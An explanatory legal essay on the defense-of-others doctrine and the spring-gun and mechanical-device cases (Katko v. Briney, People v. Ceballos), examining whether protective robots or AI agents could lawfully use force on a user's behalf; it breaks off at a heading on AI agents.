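# Defense of others and whether AI agents may use force for a user

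## When may one person use force to protect another?

Defense of others is the legal defense for a person who uses force to protect someone else from an attack. Hitting, restraining or shooting someone is ordinarily a crime, but the defender is not criminally liable if the attack was unlawful and imminent, nothing less harmful would have stopped it, and the harm done was not excessive compared with the harm threatened. Lawmakers borrowed these conditions, with small changes, from self-defense. Most legal systems have some version of this defense, and the legislators and judges who shaped it had human defenders in mind.

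Some robots, drones, vehicles and building systems can also act physically to protect a person, with or without a human operator. Whether such a machine could use force on the same ground as a human rescuer depends first on what the law requires of the human. Every case involves a defender, a person in danger (the user, when the defender is a machine) and the target of the force. The target may be an attacker or someone the defender has mistaken for one, and most of the hard cases involve mistakes.

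American criminal law differs from state to state, but much of it draws on the Model Penal Code. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, completed this template in 1962. In *Defense of Others*, Bendinelli and Edsall (1995) counted forty-one states with a statute on the subject. Five followed the Code's scheme closely, and the other thirty-six used their own wording but took broadly the same approach to honest mistakes.

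### What self-defense requires

*Model Penal Code section 3.04* allows a person to use force when he believes it "immediately necessary" to protect himself against another's unlawful force "on the present occasion". This basic rule contains nearly every element of the defense, and the rest of the section sets limits on it.

The attack must be unlawful. The *Pennsylvania Crimes Code*, which is modeled on the Model Penal Code here, defines unlawful force as force used without consent that amounts to a crime or a civil wrong. Force still counts as unlawful when the attacker has a personal defense such as youth, duress or mental incapacity. A nurse may therefore fend off a delirious patient who attacks with a knife, although no court would punish the patient. A lawful arrest does not count as an attack, and section 3.04 of the Model Penal Code bars a person from using force to resist arrest by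 someone he knows to be a peace officer, even if the arrest is unlawful. Someone who provokes a fight in order to kill or seriously injure his opponent also loses the right to use deadly force in that encounter.

Imminence is the requirement that the attack be under way or about to happen. Twenty-seven of the statutes that Bendinelli and Edsall surveyed used the word "imminent", and three more referred to an aggressor "about to use" force. A Florida court in 1927 explained the word as "near at hand, mediate rather than immediate, close rather than touching". The Code instead requires that the defensive force be immediately necessary, even if the attack is not imminent. If a kidnapper announces that he will kill his captive next week and the captive has one chance to act today, the killing is not imminent, but force may already be immediately necessary.

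Force is necessary only if nothing less harmful would have stopped the attack. This requirement limits both when a defender may act and how much force he may use. In *People v. Jordan*, a 1985 Illinois case that Bendinelli and Edsall recount, a man saw his friend pinned to the ground and choked after a quarrel over a cocaine deal. He came up behind the attacker and struck him with a walking cane, fracturing his skull almost from one side to the other. The friend needed help, but the court rejected the defense because the blow was "grossly excessive".

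Force must be proportionate to the threatened harm as well as necessary. If shooting were the only way to stop a slap, it would be necessary but still disproportionate. The Code has no separate proportionality clause and relies mainly on a limit on deadly force, which a person may use only if he believes it necessary to prevent death, serious bodily harm, kidnapping or forced sexual intercourse. States disagree about whether robbery, burglary or intrusion into a home should also justify deadly force.

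The Code and Pennsylvania law also define deadly force differently. Under the Code, it is force that the defender intends to cause death or serious bodily injury, or knows carries a substantial risk of doing so. Pennsylvania's definition covers any force "readily capable" of causing such harm in the circumstances. A defender who does not know how dangerous his blow is may therefore be using deadly force in Pennsylvania but not under the Code.

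Section 3.04 also treats confinement as a form of protective force. A defender may lock an attacker in a room, but he must take all reasonable measures to release the attacker as soon as he knows he can do so safely. This duty continues after the danger has passed, so he has to keep paying attention to the attacker.

A person may have a duty to retreat only before using deadly force. Under the Code, he may not use such force if he knows he can avoid the need for it "with complete safety" by withdrawing, by handing over a thing to someone who claims a right to it, or by complying with a demand not to do something he has no duty to do. He need not retreat from his own home, or usually from his workplace, unless he started the fight. Many states have dropped the duty. Wyoming's statute, for example, removes it for anyone attacked in a place where he may lawfully be, provided that he is not the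 initial aggressor and is doing nothing illegal. Minnesota's high court, by contrast, extended the duty to a man who had held off potential attackers with a weapon, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Minnesota's 'Draconian' Self-Defense Ruling Exposes Loophole In Wyoming Law* (2024). Justice Paul Thissen, joined by one colleague, dissented, arguing that a jury should have decided whether the man's whole response was reasonable, with retreat as one consideration.

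### What the defender has to believe

All of these conditions apply to the situation as the defender saw it. The Code refers only to what the actor "believes". Most states add "reasonably", so the belief may be mistaken but must be one that an ordinary careful person could have held in the same situation. New Jersey adopted the Code's section on protecting others almost word for word, but the *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2023) add "reasonably" at the key points.

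Simons (2008), in *Self-Defense*, breaks the standard test into beliefs about six facts: that an aggressor was threatening harm, how serious the harm would be, that force would prevent it, that the force would be similarly serious, that the harm would otherwise happen immediately, and that no milder alternative was available. By his count, only four American jurisdictions judge these beliefs solely by whether they were honestly held.

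Simons thinks the list requires clearer thinking than a person under attack can manage. In *Valentine v. Commonwealth* (Virginia, 1948), the defendant was cutting flowers when a larger woman struck her from behind. She struck back with closed fists, forgetting that one hand held an open knife, and killed the woman. She may have had no belief about how much force she was using. In *People v. Aponte* (1979), a man who had been robbed at gunpoint earlier in the day shot one of the robbers, who had come back and drawn a gun. Asked why he had not driven off, he said that he had not even known the engine was running. Read literally, the law would deny both defendants a full defense because they lacked the required beliefs, although juries are probably more lenient in practice. Simons would instead allow the defense to a person who acted in order to defend himself if he showed reasonable self-control.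 His proposal is sensible for people, but it makes allowance for fear and surprise, so anyone claiming the same latitude for a machine would need a different justification.

Once there is some evidence of the defense, New Jersey Courts tell juries that the State must disprove it beyond a reasonable doubt. Even if the defender is acquitted, the Code does not stop the target from suing for damages where civil law provides a remedy.

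### From protecting a household to protecting a stranger

Section 3.05 of the Code carries these rules over to the protection of someone else. It sets three conditions:

- The defender could have used the same force to protect himself against the injury that he believes threatens the other person.
- On the facts as the defender believes them to be, the other person could have used that force in self-defense.
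- The defender believes that his intervention is necessary for the other person's protection.

The defender does not need a family tie or prior relationship with the person they protect. Hawaii's version also covers people who are especially unable to protect themselves because of infancy, infirmity or another physical condition, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-305*.

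Defense of others needs its own rule on retreat because a rescuer who runs away may save only himself. Under the Pennsylvania text, which reproduces the Code's scheme, a defender need not retreat, surrender property or comply with a demand unless he knows that doing so will make the other person completely safe. If the other person could reach complete safety by retreating and would have had to do so, the defender must try to get him to leave before using force, provided the defender knows that this would work. Each of them may stand his ground in the other's home or workplace as he could in his own. A bodyguard who can put a client in a car and drive away should do that first. The same priorities would suit a protective machine, which may often respond best to a threat by opening a door or moving its user.

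The privilege to defend strangers is fairly recent. Courts often derived the right to defend another from the right to defend oneself; a Kentucky court wrote in 1943 that whatever a person may lawfully do for himself he may lawfully do for another. Bendinelli and Edsall point out that this derivation cannot explain why the common law limited the privilege to members of a household. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, instead traced the privilege to a man's protection of what was his, in which he included wife, child, parent and servant.

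When the Supreme Court of New Jersey considered a killing in defense of another in *State v. Fair* (1965), the state's homicide statute still listed husband, wife, parent, child, brother, sister, "master, mistress or servant". Masters and servants could therefore use force to defend each other. A servant defending a master is the nearest historical counterpart to a machine defending its user, with the large difference that the servant was a person who could stand trial for what he did.

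In many jurisdictions, people could defend strangers under a separate rule that allowed anyone to use force to prevent a serious crime, which could include an assault. Legislatures later dropped the lists of people who could be defended. By 1995, twenty-nine of the forty-one statutes covered self-defense and defense of others together, and the other twelve linked the two by cross-reference.

### The rescuer who helps the wrong person

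Once the law let people defend anyone, courts had to decide how to treat a rescuer who misjudged the situation. Many adopted the alter ego rule, under which a rescuer has a defense only if the person he protected actually had a right of self-defense. If the apparent victim had started the fight, the rescuer was liable for using force even if he hadn't known that.

The best-known application is the New York Court of Appeals' *People v. Young* (1962). Two plainclothes detectives in Manhattan came upon an argument between a motorist and a man named McGriff, who refused to leave the roadway. A crowd gathered. One detective identified himself to McGriff and arrested him, and McGriff resisted. Gerald Young then came out of the crowd and punched the other detective in the head. In the struggle, Young fell on the arresting detective and injured his kneecap. Young testified that he had seen two white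 men of about fifty pulling at a crying Black youth whose trousers had nearly come off. He did not know about the arrest, and he asked nobody what was going on.

A trial court convicted Young of third-degree assault. The intermediate appeals court threw out the conviction, and the state's highest court restored it by five votes to two. The majority thought a rule excusing such mistakes "would not be conducive to an orderly society". It reasoned that a person's right to defend another should not ordinarily exceed that other person's right to defend himself, and McGriff had no right to fight off a lawful arrest. The majority added that third-degree assault required only intent to strike the blow, which Young plainly had.

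Judge Froessel pointed out in dissent that New York's homicide statute already protected a person who killed in defense of another under a reasonable mistake. After the decision, Young would therefore have had a stronger defense if he had killed the detective, reasonably believing that McGriff faced grave injury, than he had for punching him. Froessel would not have acquitted Young but would have sent the case back for a finding on whether his belief was reasonable. Young might have lost on that point too, because he rushed in without asking anyone what was happening.

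New Jersey had taken the opposite course a few months earlier. In *State v. Chiarello* (1961), decided by the Superior Court of NewJersey, Appellate Division, the defendant was a camp employee who woke after one in the morning to breaking glass and cries for help. By his account, he went out with a rifle and a flashlight and saw one man choking a co-worker, William Edwards, while another kicked Edwards in the head. He shouted at them to stop and fired two shots over their heads. When they continued, he shot them both; they survived. All three men in the fight had been drinking for hours, and Edwards later agreed that he had expected a beating, not death. The trial judge told the jury to treat Chiarello as Edwards' "alter ego" and assume he knew everything Edwards knew, so it did not matter how reasonably Chiarello had interpreted what he saw.

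The appeals court rejected the instruction after setting out the arguments on both sides. The best argument for the alter ego rule is that a person lawfully defending himself can look like the aggressor to a newcomer, who under a reasonable-belief rule may kill him and go free. The court replied that the law already leaves some deaths of innocent people unpunished where nobody had a guilty mind. It also drew on a 1937 article by Jerome Michael and Herbert Wechsler, who accepted that outsiders are more likely than victims to confuse attacker with attacked. They treated this as a reason to demand more of the rescuer, who must allow for how hard it is to read a scuffle and for the chance that the victim has the situation under control. The law can forbid imprudent intervention without forbidding all intervention.

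In *State v. Fair*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey extended the reasonable-belief rule to killings. John Lynn had been drinking in a Newark kitchen when Aaron Rudesel hit and then cut Dollie Fair, who had struck at Rudesel with a paring knife. According to one witness, Lynn stepped between them and slashed at Rudesel. Rudesel died of a stab wound. The trial judge explained self-defense to the jury but said nothing about defending Fair. The Supreme Court reversed Lynn's conviction even though his lawyer had not objected. It held that Lynn was entitled to have a jury decide whether he believed Fair was in danger, whether that belief was reasonable, and whether the force seemed necessary. The justices thought it unjust to convict someone who selflessly tries to protect an apparent victim, and they doubted that bystanders would help if the law punished them for it.

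That last argument is weaker than it sounds. A Maryland judge made it in 1982 by linking the alter ego rule to the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, when neighbors supposedly stood by for fear of the legal consequences. Later research has discredited much of the familiar story about those neighbors, and few people in a street fight know which rule their state follows. The argument from guilt, that the rule punishes a rescuer for facts he did not know, is stronger. But it depends on the rescuer having a mind that can be innocent, as a human does. The target can still complain of being hurt by mistake, whatever kind of defender caused the injury.

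Wyoming switched rules only recently. In the Wyoming Supreme Court case *Marty May Smith v. The State of Wyoming* (2021), a bartender's former boyfriend, Douglas Haar, repeatedly went after her new boyfriend, Jessie Johnson, in a convenience store at 2 a.m. Johnson put Haar in a chokehold, and Smith held Haar's free arm to stop him from punching. They held him that way for more than six minutes, and Haar died. A jury convicted Smith as an accessory to involuntary manslaughter and aggravated assault, while a separate jury acquitted Johnson of all charges.

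The court rejected the alter ego rule for two reasons based on Wyoming's own code. The state had abolished common-law crimes, but the rule in effect created criminal liability out of imputed knowledge. The self-defense statute also protected an honest belief in danger "whether the danger is real or apparent", which would make no sense if defenders were liable for facts they could not see. A jury should therefore have considered whether Smith knew, or should have known, that Johnson was using unreasonable force. The court kept the restriction that a person who starts a conflict cannot claim to be defending someone else in it unless she has first withdrawn, and it left the jury to decide whether Smith had started this one.

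In 1995, Bendinelli and Edsall named Ohio as the only state that still appeared to follow the old rule. The Wyoming decision shows that the rule lasted longer than their survey suggested, mainly in states where it came from court decisions and no statute had replaced it.

### Careless mistakes and injured bystanders

Under older statutes, a defender who made an honest but unreasonable mistake could lose the whole defense and be convicted of murder. Under Section 3.09 of the Code, a defender who was reckless or negligent in forming his belief, or in failing to learn something that mattered, loses the defense only for crimes that require no more than recklessness or negligence. A rescuer who carelessly misreads a scene and kills the wrong man would face a charge such as negligent homicide, not murder.

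Critics find this illogical. Dissenting in a 1988 Kentucky case, Justice Vance objected that an intentional killing cannot become a reckless one because the killer's reasons were bad. The Code's drafters argued that someone who kills for money and someone who kills in the mistaken belief that he is saving a life do not deserve the same label. Their argument is persuasive about blame, but legislators have been wary of it. Hawaii copied the Code's structure and then added a "reasonable man" standard. According to the official notes in the Hawaii State Legislature's *HRS 0703 0310*, the state's section on careless beliefs may no longer match what lawmakers intended.

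Under Section 3.09, a defender who recklessly or negligently injures an innocent bystander, or puts one at risk, loses the defense for that injury or risk, even if the defender was right about the attacker and right to intervene.

### Justification, excuse and everyone else at the scene

Lawyers divide defenses into justifications, which make an act permissible, and excuses, which leave the act wrong but free the person from legal blame. Self-defense and defense of others are the standard justifications, and insanity is the standard excuse. Since both kinds of defense lead to acquittal, the Code's drafters doubted that a strict division was worth the trouble.

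The distinction between justification and excuse matters to anyone who equips another person to use force, or sends something to use force for them. *Justification versus Excuse* gives the example of a person who supplies a gun. If the recipient uses it in justified self-defense, the supplier has assisted a lawful act and is guilty of nothing. If the recipient kills under an insane delusion, he may go free while the sane supplier faces conviction for murder, because an excuse applies only to the person who has it.

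The distinction also affects what the target may do. Self-defense is permitted only against unlawful force, so an attacker has no right to fight back against a justified defender, and a third person who understands the situation has no right to help the attacker. An excused attack is still unlawful, so the target may resist it and others may help the target, as with the delirious patient.

Reasonable mistakes fit badly into this scheme. If a court calls Young's punch justified, it would seem to follow that Murphy, an officer making a lawful arrest, could not lawfully ward it off, which is absurd. If the punch is merely excused, both detectives keep their right to resist. Valente, dissenting in the intermediate court in *People v. Young*, asked whether Young's ignorance and mistaken belief excused the crime. Most American statutes nonetheless speak of justification, and Simons defends that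 usage because a rule about reasonable belief guides people before they act, when appearances are all they have. His reasoning explains why the rescuer should go unpunished, but it gives an innocent target no reason to submit, and a sound rule has to leave the target's right of defense intact.

### How other countries draw the line

English law is more lenient about mistakes than the law in most American states. An honest belief is enough, even if it is unreasonable, but the force must still be reasonable on the facts as the defender believed them to be. A mistake caused by voluntary intoxication does not count. In *R v Williams (Gladstone)* (1983), which closely resembles Young's case, a man punched someone he thought was assaulting a youth but who was actually trying to hold the youth after a robbery. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the jury had been told that the mistake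 had to be reasonable.

Section 32 of the German Criminal Code covers defense against a present unlawful attack "on oneself or another", so a person who helps someone under attack has the same right as the victim. German law is also looser on proportionality, since, as Simons reports, the defense fails only if the response is grossly disproportionate to the threat. On the prevailing German view, a helper may not use defensive force on behalf of a victim who has freely decided against it, a restriction with no obvious equivalent in the Model Penal Code. French law, like most American law, requires beliefs that are both honest and reasonable.

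Section 34 of Canada's Criminal Code replaced a complicated set of older provisions in 2013. The defender must believe on reasonable grounds that someone is using or threatening force against them or another person, must act to protect themselves or that person, and must act reasonably in the circumstances. To decide whether the act was reasonable, the court weighs factors such as whether the threat was imminent, whether other means were available, whether the response was proportionate, whether weapons were involved, the parties' size, age and physical capabilities, their history, and the defender's own role in the incident. No single factor is decisive, which gives judges flexibility but makes the outcome harder to predict.

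Article 36 of Japan's Penal Code exempts from punishment an unavoidable act to protect one's own rights or another person's against imminent and unlawful infringement. It also lets a court reduce or remit the punishment of a defender who uses excessive force. All of these systems allow force on behalf of a stranger. They differ mostly over who bears the consequences of an unreasonable mistake and how far the harm a defender does may exceed the harm it prevents.

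### Is anyone obliged to step in?

The law allows people to defend others but usually does not require it. In most of the United States, as in England, a passer-by who watches an assault and does nothing commits no crime. Some relationships do create a duty. A parent must take reasonable steps to protect a child, and a bodyguard or nurse may owe protection under a contract. A few states, including Vermont, also require people to give reasonable assistance to someone in grave danger when they can do so safely.

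Continental codes go further and can require a person to help. Germany punishes failure to give necessary and reasonable help in an emergency, and France punishes a person who could have prevented a serious attack on someone by immediate action, without risk to himself or others, and chose not to. Calling the police will often satisfy such a duty. A duty to protect does not increase the force that the protector may use. A hired bodyguard without police powers must stay within the same limits of necessity and proportionality as a passing stranger.

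## May a person leave defensive force to a device set up in advance?

Young, Chiarello and Lynn were all present when they used force, and each could have held back at the last moment. A protective machine may have to act while its owner sleeps or is miles away. Courts have considered a simpler version of this problem in cases about spring guns, which are firearms rigged to fire when an intruder trips a wire or opens a door. Landowners once used them to guard woods, gardens and barns. These cases are the closest precedent for force that someone arranges in advance and a mechanism applies later. Nearly all of them concern thieves and trespassers, however, so they are an imperfect guide to a machine that protects a person from attack.

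### English woods and an Iowa farmhouse

In *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820), a man entered a wood knowing that its owner had set spring guns there, and he accidentally set one off by stepping on a wire. The Court of King's Bench refused him damages. Justice Holroyd reasoned that a trespasser with express notice of the guns fires the shot himself when he steps on the wire. Yet the court conceded that announcing an intention to shoot trespassers does not give an owner the right to shoot one he catches in the act.

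Bohlen and Burns (1926), in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*, found these two positions hard to reconcile. Someone who walks on past a shouted threat hopes that the owner will relent, and someone who walks into the wood hopes to miss the tripwire. Both take a risk, but neither consents to being shot. A warning notice on a machine can replace the warning that a guard must give before using force he is entitled to use, but it cannot entitle anyone to use more force than that.

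*Ilott* drew strong protest, and Parliament overrode it seven years later. The 1827 Act made it a misdemeanor to set a spring gun, or any other engine calculated to kill or cause grievous bodily harm, with intent to harm trespassers. It exempted devices that protected a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise. In 1828 a different court awarded damages to a man who had gone into a garden after a fowl and set off a gun that nobody had warned him about. Chief Justice Best, who had also sat in *Ilott*, inferred from the owner's silence that he wanted to injure trespassers, not merely keep them out.

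American judges never accepted *Ilott* in full, and Connecticut's high court dismissed it in 1840 as an outgrowth of the English game laws. But many protected an owner whose device happened to hit someone he could lawfully have shot in person. Results varied because courts disagreed about which buildings and crimes justified shooting. In *United States v. Gilliam*, a District of Columbia case that Bohlen and Burns date to 1882, a spring gun killed a man entering a goose house at night to steal. The court held the killing justified because the goose house was part of the grounds of the home. In 1924, by contrast, a Missouri court held a man guilty of manslaughter after his spring gun killed a 17-year-old burglar at a soft-drink stand that held less than six dollars' worth of goods.

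The most famous of these cases is *Katko v. Briney* (1971), a suit for damages that reached the Supreme Court of Iowa. Bertha Briney had inherited a farmhouse that stood empty, and for ten years intruders broke its windows and took household items. She and her husband Edward boarded it up and posted "no trespass" signs. In June 1967 they tied a 20-gauge shotgun to an iron bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom doorknob. Edward first aimed at stomach height, then lowered the barrel to the legs at his wife's suggestion. Five weeks later Marvin Katko, a gas station attendant who collected old bottles and fruit jars, climbed in through a porch window and opened the bedroom door. The shot blew away part of his shinbone and put him in the hospital for forty days. He pleaded guilty to petty theft and paid a $50 fine. Then he sued, and a local jury awarded him $20,000 for his injuries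 and $10,000 in punitive damages.

The Iowa justices upheld the judgment. They relied on the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of the law of civil wrongs, which says that an owner cannot do "indirectly and by a mechanical device" what he could not do in person. The Brineys could not lawfully have shot a man to protect fruit jars, so they could not lawfully set up a shotgun to shoot him. The majority expressed no view on whether punitive damages were proper, because the Brineys' lawyers had not raised the point at trial.

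Justice Larson dissented because he thought liability should depend on what the owners intended when they set the gun. He would have let a jury decide whether they meant only to scare people. The facts give little support to that intent, since Edward Briney loaded the gun with a live shell, hid it from view and admitted that he wanted to keep the element of surprise. Still, Larson noticed a real problem. An absent owner makes all his choices when he installs the device, and a court that looks only at the injury never examines them.

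### The pistol on the garage door

Under *Katko*, a device may not do more than its owner could lawfully do. The owner of a protective machine would need the converse, that a device may do whatever its owner could lawfully do. Don Ceballos made that argument to the Supreme Court of California in *People v. Ceballos* (1974).

Ceballos lived alone above his garage in San Anselmo. He sometimes slept in the garage and kept about $2,500 worth of property there. In March 1970 someone stole tools from his home, and on May 12 he found that somebody had bent the garage lock and tried to pry a door open. The next day he fixed a loaded .22 caliber pistol inside, pointed it at the middle of the doors and wired it to fire if one of them was opened several inches.

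Stephen, who was 16, and Robert, who was 15, had damaged the lock. They came back on the afternoon of May 15 while Ceballos was out. Neither carried a gun or a knife. After they looked through the windows and saw nobody, Stephen took off the lock with a crowbar. As he pulled the door outward, a bullet hit him in the face. He testified that he had gone there for musical equipment he could sell to pay a debt, but did not know whether he would have stolen anything. Ceballos told the police that "he didn't have much and he wanted to protect what he did have." At trial he added that he had not wanted to come home some night and find a desperate thief inside.

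A jury convicted him of assault with a deadly weapon, and the judge put him on probation. On appeal he argued that the pistol's shot was lawful because he could lawfully have shot a burglar if he had been at home, and *Gilliam* and similar cases allowed a person to do indirectly what he could do directly. All seven justices disagreed. They gave three reasons, and anyone defending the use of a protective machine has to answer each of them separately.

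**The device has no discretion.** A trap gun endangers children, firefighters and police officers as much as thieves. A person on the spot may realize that deadly force is unnecessary, the court observed, but these devices are "without mercy or discretion". In 1923, a Virginia court upheld the murder conviction of a shopkeeper whose spring gun had killed a policeman trying the shop door.

**Liability would depend on luck.** Suppose two owners wire identical pistols to identical doors. A murderer opens one door and a lost child opens the other. Under Ceballos's rule, the first owner has committed no crime and the second has committed a grave one, although both did the same thing in the same state of mind. Borrowing a phrase from the drafters of the Model Penal Code, the court objected that such a rule makes liability depend on "fortuitous results" and gives nobody a workable standard to follow.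 Luck alone would decide whether Ceballos had done anything wrong. Criminal law tolerates luck in a more limited way when it punishes a reckless driver who kills someone more severely than one who doesn't, since both drivers have done wrong. The court limited its objection to criminal law and left open the rule for damages suits, where it is less strange to make a man pay for a risk that turned out badly.

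Ceballos would have lost even under his own rule, because nobody inside was in danger. California's homicide statute appeared to justify killing to prevent any felony, but the court confined it to "forcible and atrocious" crimes such as murder, rape and robbery. Burglary did not always qualify, because the state had come to define it so broadly that it covered walking into a store meaning to steal. The justices thought it would be absurd to let a store detective kill a shoplifter on that ground. A burglary justified deadly force only if it threatened death or serious injury, or reasonably seemed to, and the two boys were the only people on the premises. The court distinguished an older case in which a café owner hid in his café after dark and shot a burglar, partly because that owner was in the building. Ceballos's fear of meeting a thief on some later evening did not justify the shooting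 either.

The opinion does not settle what would happen if a pistol guarded an occupied bedroom and shot an armed attacker. The court's refusal to adopt the rule in criminal cases is broad enough to cover that situation, but the justices were not deciding such a case. The argument for the device is also strongest there. *Spring Guns*, a section of a criminal-law textbook, points out that a gun that stops an intruder at the door spares the occupant a confrontation, which matters most to people who are old, infirm or unable to handle a weapon. The device's advocates call it the occupant's "agent" and see no reason why the means should matter once the law permits the force.

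Bohlen and Burns had some sympathy with this view. They compared a householder whose spring gun hits an unforeseeable innocent visitor with someone who fires carefully at a murderous attacker and hits a passer-by. The person who fires is normally not liable to the passer-by. The comparison is fair if the householder sets the gun only when no innocent person is likely to come. However, they admitted that no decision supported it.

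### What the statutes allow

Legislators have mostly solved the problem by banning the dangerous devices and tolerating the mild ones. Section 3.06(5) of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) extends the right to protect property to the use of a device on three conditions:

- Its user has not designed it to cause death or serious bodily injury, and does not know it to create a substantial risk of either.
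- Using it to keep people out is reasonable in the circumstances as the user believes them to be.
- People customarily use such a device for the purpose, or the user takes reasonable care to let probable intruders know about it.

Pennsylvania copied this almost word for word. Under the *Pennsylvania Crimes Code*, a householder may use deadly force against someone who has entered his dwelling if he has no reason to think the entry lawful or to think that lesser force would end it. He may not set up a device to use deadly force in the same circumstances. In Hawaii, a 1939 decision had let a defendant do through a device what he could have done if present. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-306* explains that the state's code ended that rule by forbidding deadly devices "under any circumstances".

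These statutes differ on when to judge the owner's belief. The Model Penal Code refers to the circumstances "as the actor believes them to be" and does not specify a time. Pennsylvania allows a person defending himself to estimate the need for force on the facts as he sees them "when the force is used", but its clause on devices does not repeat those words. The Texas Penal Code's *Use of Device to Protect Property* (2025) requires that the device be reasonable in the circumstances as the owner reasonably believes them to be "when he installs the device". It has the same bar on deadly devices but does not require that the device be customary or that people be warned of it.

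Older court decisions considered a third factor, what the intruder was actually doing. Under the *Restatement*, an owner escaped liability only if the intruder was in fact dangerous or intent on certain serious crimes, regardless of how dangerous he would have looked. Texas once took this approach. In a 1903 case about a melon patch, a court there treated an owner who set spring guns as taking the risk that whoever tripped them was innocent.

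Judging the owner by whether the device was reasonable when he installed it removes luck, because nothing a later visitor does can change the answer. It also fits the facts, since an absent owner has no belief about the intruder when the device goes off. But if the device hurts someone by mistake, it may be that nobody did anything wrong. That is tolerable when the worst likely injury is a bruise or a fright, and much less so when it is death, so a rule that judges the owner at installation should come with a ban on deadly devices. The moment of installation is also harder to identify for a robot than for a shotgun. If the maker changes the robot's software every month, a machine that its owner judged reasonable in January may behave quite differently by June.

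### Fences, dogs and alarms

Courts have almost always allowed barbed wire fences, although barbed wire, like a spring gun, can injure a lost hiker as easily as a burglar. In an 1899 Massachusetts case, a landowner who had strung barbed wire to stop people taking a short cut owed nothing to a man who hurt himself crossing it. In Pennsylvania in 1890, a pedestrian who slipped on an icy sidewalk and impaled his hand on a spiked railing also lost his case. The chief justice remarked that the spikes were useful for keeping out mischievous boys.

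These decisions conflict with the rule that an owner may not do indirectly what he could not do directly, since no landowner could lawfully jab a harmless trespasser with a spike. Bohlen and Burns therefore doubted that the common law contained any such general rule. They explained the fence cases by weighing the harm against the need. The injury is usually slight, and only a little worse than what the owner could have inflicted in person. People can see a fence, or at least know that fences of that kind are common, so it deters more often than it hurts. Nobody can patrol every yard of a boundary. Where one of these facts was missing, owners had to pay for the harm, as when cattle became tangled in badly strung wire.

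Dogs fit the same pattern. A watchdog has some power to discriminate, but Bohlen and Burns noted that it recognizes only the most frequent lawful visitors. They classed dogs by the injury each was likely to inflict, so a large, ferocious dog could be treated like a spring gun and a small one like a fence. The comparison weakens the argument that the spring-gun cases don't apply to a robot with a little intelligence.

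Devices that only frighten people are the easiest to justify. In 1857 an English court considered a wire that set off a loud explosion, which threw a man down and slightly injured his face and eyes. He could not recover damages under the 1827 Act, because a device calculated to cause alarm was not one calculated to kill or do grievous harm. Many security robots also do no more than cause alarm, and the law of spring guns hardly applies to robots used in this way. *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) describes a model that patrols, sends alerts and records evidence, and a promotional video in which a man peering through windows runs away as soon as two of the robots roll up.

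### Is a discerning robot still a spring gun?

The owner of a security robot that can tell a threat from a mistake might argue that courts should not treat it as a spring gun. This argument concerns only machines that choose for themselves. The Regulatory Review's *The Future of Policing* (2017) summarized work on police use of intelligent machines by Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis. In *Policing Police Robots*, she stressed that the robot Dallas police used to kill a gunman in 2016 was remote-controlled and could make no decisions of its own. A person chose the moment and the target, so that robot raised none of the problems of a trap.

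That argument is strong as far as discretion goes. Bohlen and Burns wrote that a device could not distinguish a lawful visitor from an intruder, choose the right amount of force, or give a warning. A robot with cameras, several ways of responding and a loudspeaker could in principle do all three. It could also comply with the Model Penal Code's rule that a person protecting property must first ask the intruder to stop, unless asking would be useless or dangerous or would come too late. No spring gun ever satisfied that rule. The California court also did not set a high standard for human judgment. It relied on the "possibility" that someone on the spot would see that deadly force was unnecessary, and people on the spot often misjudge that.

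The way courts treated watchmen also supports the robot's owner. An owner was not liable if a human deputy he left in charge honestly mistook a harmless visitor for a burglar and shot him, but he was liable if a spring gun shot the same visitor in the same circumstances. Bohlen and Burns admitted that this looks arbitrary at first. They explained it with *State v. Green*, a 1921 case in which the South Carolina court pointed out that a defender must show both that he believed in the danger and that a reasonable person would have believed in it. The requirement of actual belief protects innocent visitors, because a person who has to form a belief may look again and realize that the visitor is harmless. A robot that examined each visitor would give some of the same protection, and its owner could plausibly ask for the watchman's rule. But the watchman could also stand trial for a killing that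 he did not honestly think necessary, and a robot cannot. Whether the robot's output counts as anyone's belief is a separate question.

How much of the objection remains depends on what the robot can recognize. The Virginia policeman was trying a shop door, which is also what a burglar does. A robot that treated everyone who tried a locked door as a burglar would endanger innocent people as the spring gun did, even with better sensors. Mercy is even harder to build in. A person who is legally entitled to shoot may decline to for reasons nobody wrote down beforehand, but a machine can decline only in the cases its designers or training have prepared it for.

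A robot's ability to tell the guilty from the innocent does less to keep luck from deciding the owner's guilt. Like Ceballos, the owner finishes his part when he switches the device on, and he has no control over what happens afterwards. A more accurate robot would hurt fewer innocent people, but under the old rule each owner's guilt would still depend on whether one of the rare mistakes happened at his door. The Texas approach deals with this better than any improvement in the robot's judgment could, because a court would judge the owner by what he knew about the machine when he installed it, including how often it makes mistakes. Under present law, however, the owner of an armed robot can't rely on this approach. The statutes exclude any device designed to cause death or serious injury, even one that injures only the guilty. Where such a statute is in force and the robot is guarding property,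 legislators would have to change the law before a court could exempt a discerning machine.

Better discernment does not justify shooting an intruder when the building is empty. The boys at the garage were real burglars, so shooting them would have been wrong even if a robot had identified them correctly. If anything, it would have been harder to excuse than the pistol shot, because the robot could have established that nobody was home. Meyerowitz asks whether an owner may use security robots to protect personal property by seriously injuring or killing thieves. Under the reasoning of *Katko* and *Ceballos*, he may not, however discerning the robots are. The same holds if an intruder attacks the robot itself, since a robot is also property.

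The position is different when the machine has a person to protect. *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* (Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues, 2023) defines its subject as force a robot uses to protect someone in its care from an immediate physical threat when safe retreat is not possible. Its examples are care robots, cleaning robots and vehicles that happen to be nearby when an attack begins, and a house that opens a door for the victim and raises barriers against the attacker. In such cases someone is in danger, and the machine's presence beside its user does more to meet the California court's objection than any ability to tell people apart.

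The device statutes also do not apply here, because they regulate devices that protect property. Although Hawaii's official commentary mentions forbidding deadly devices in any circumstances, it leaves cases in which someone fears bodily injury to the sections on self-protection and the protection of others. The Model Penal Code's versions of those sections contain no clause permitting or forbidding devices. They require an "actor" who believes that force is immediately necessary on the present occasion. An owner who switched on a robot months ago and is now asleep does not have that belief.

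## Whose act and whose belief count when an AI agent uses force?

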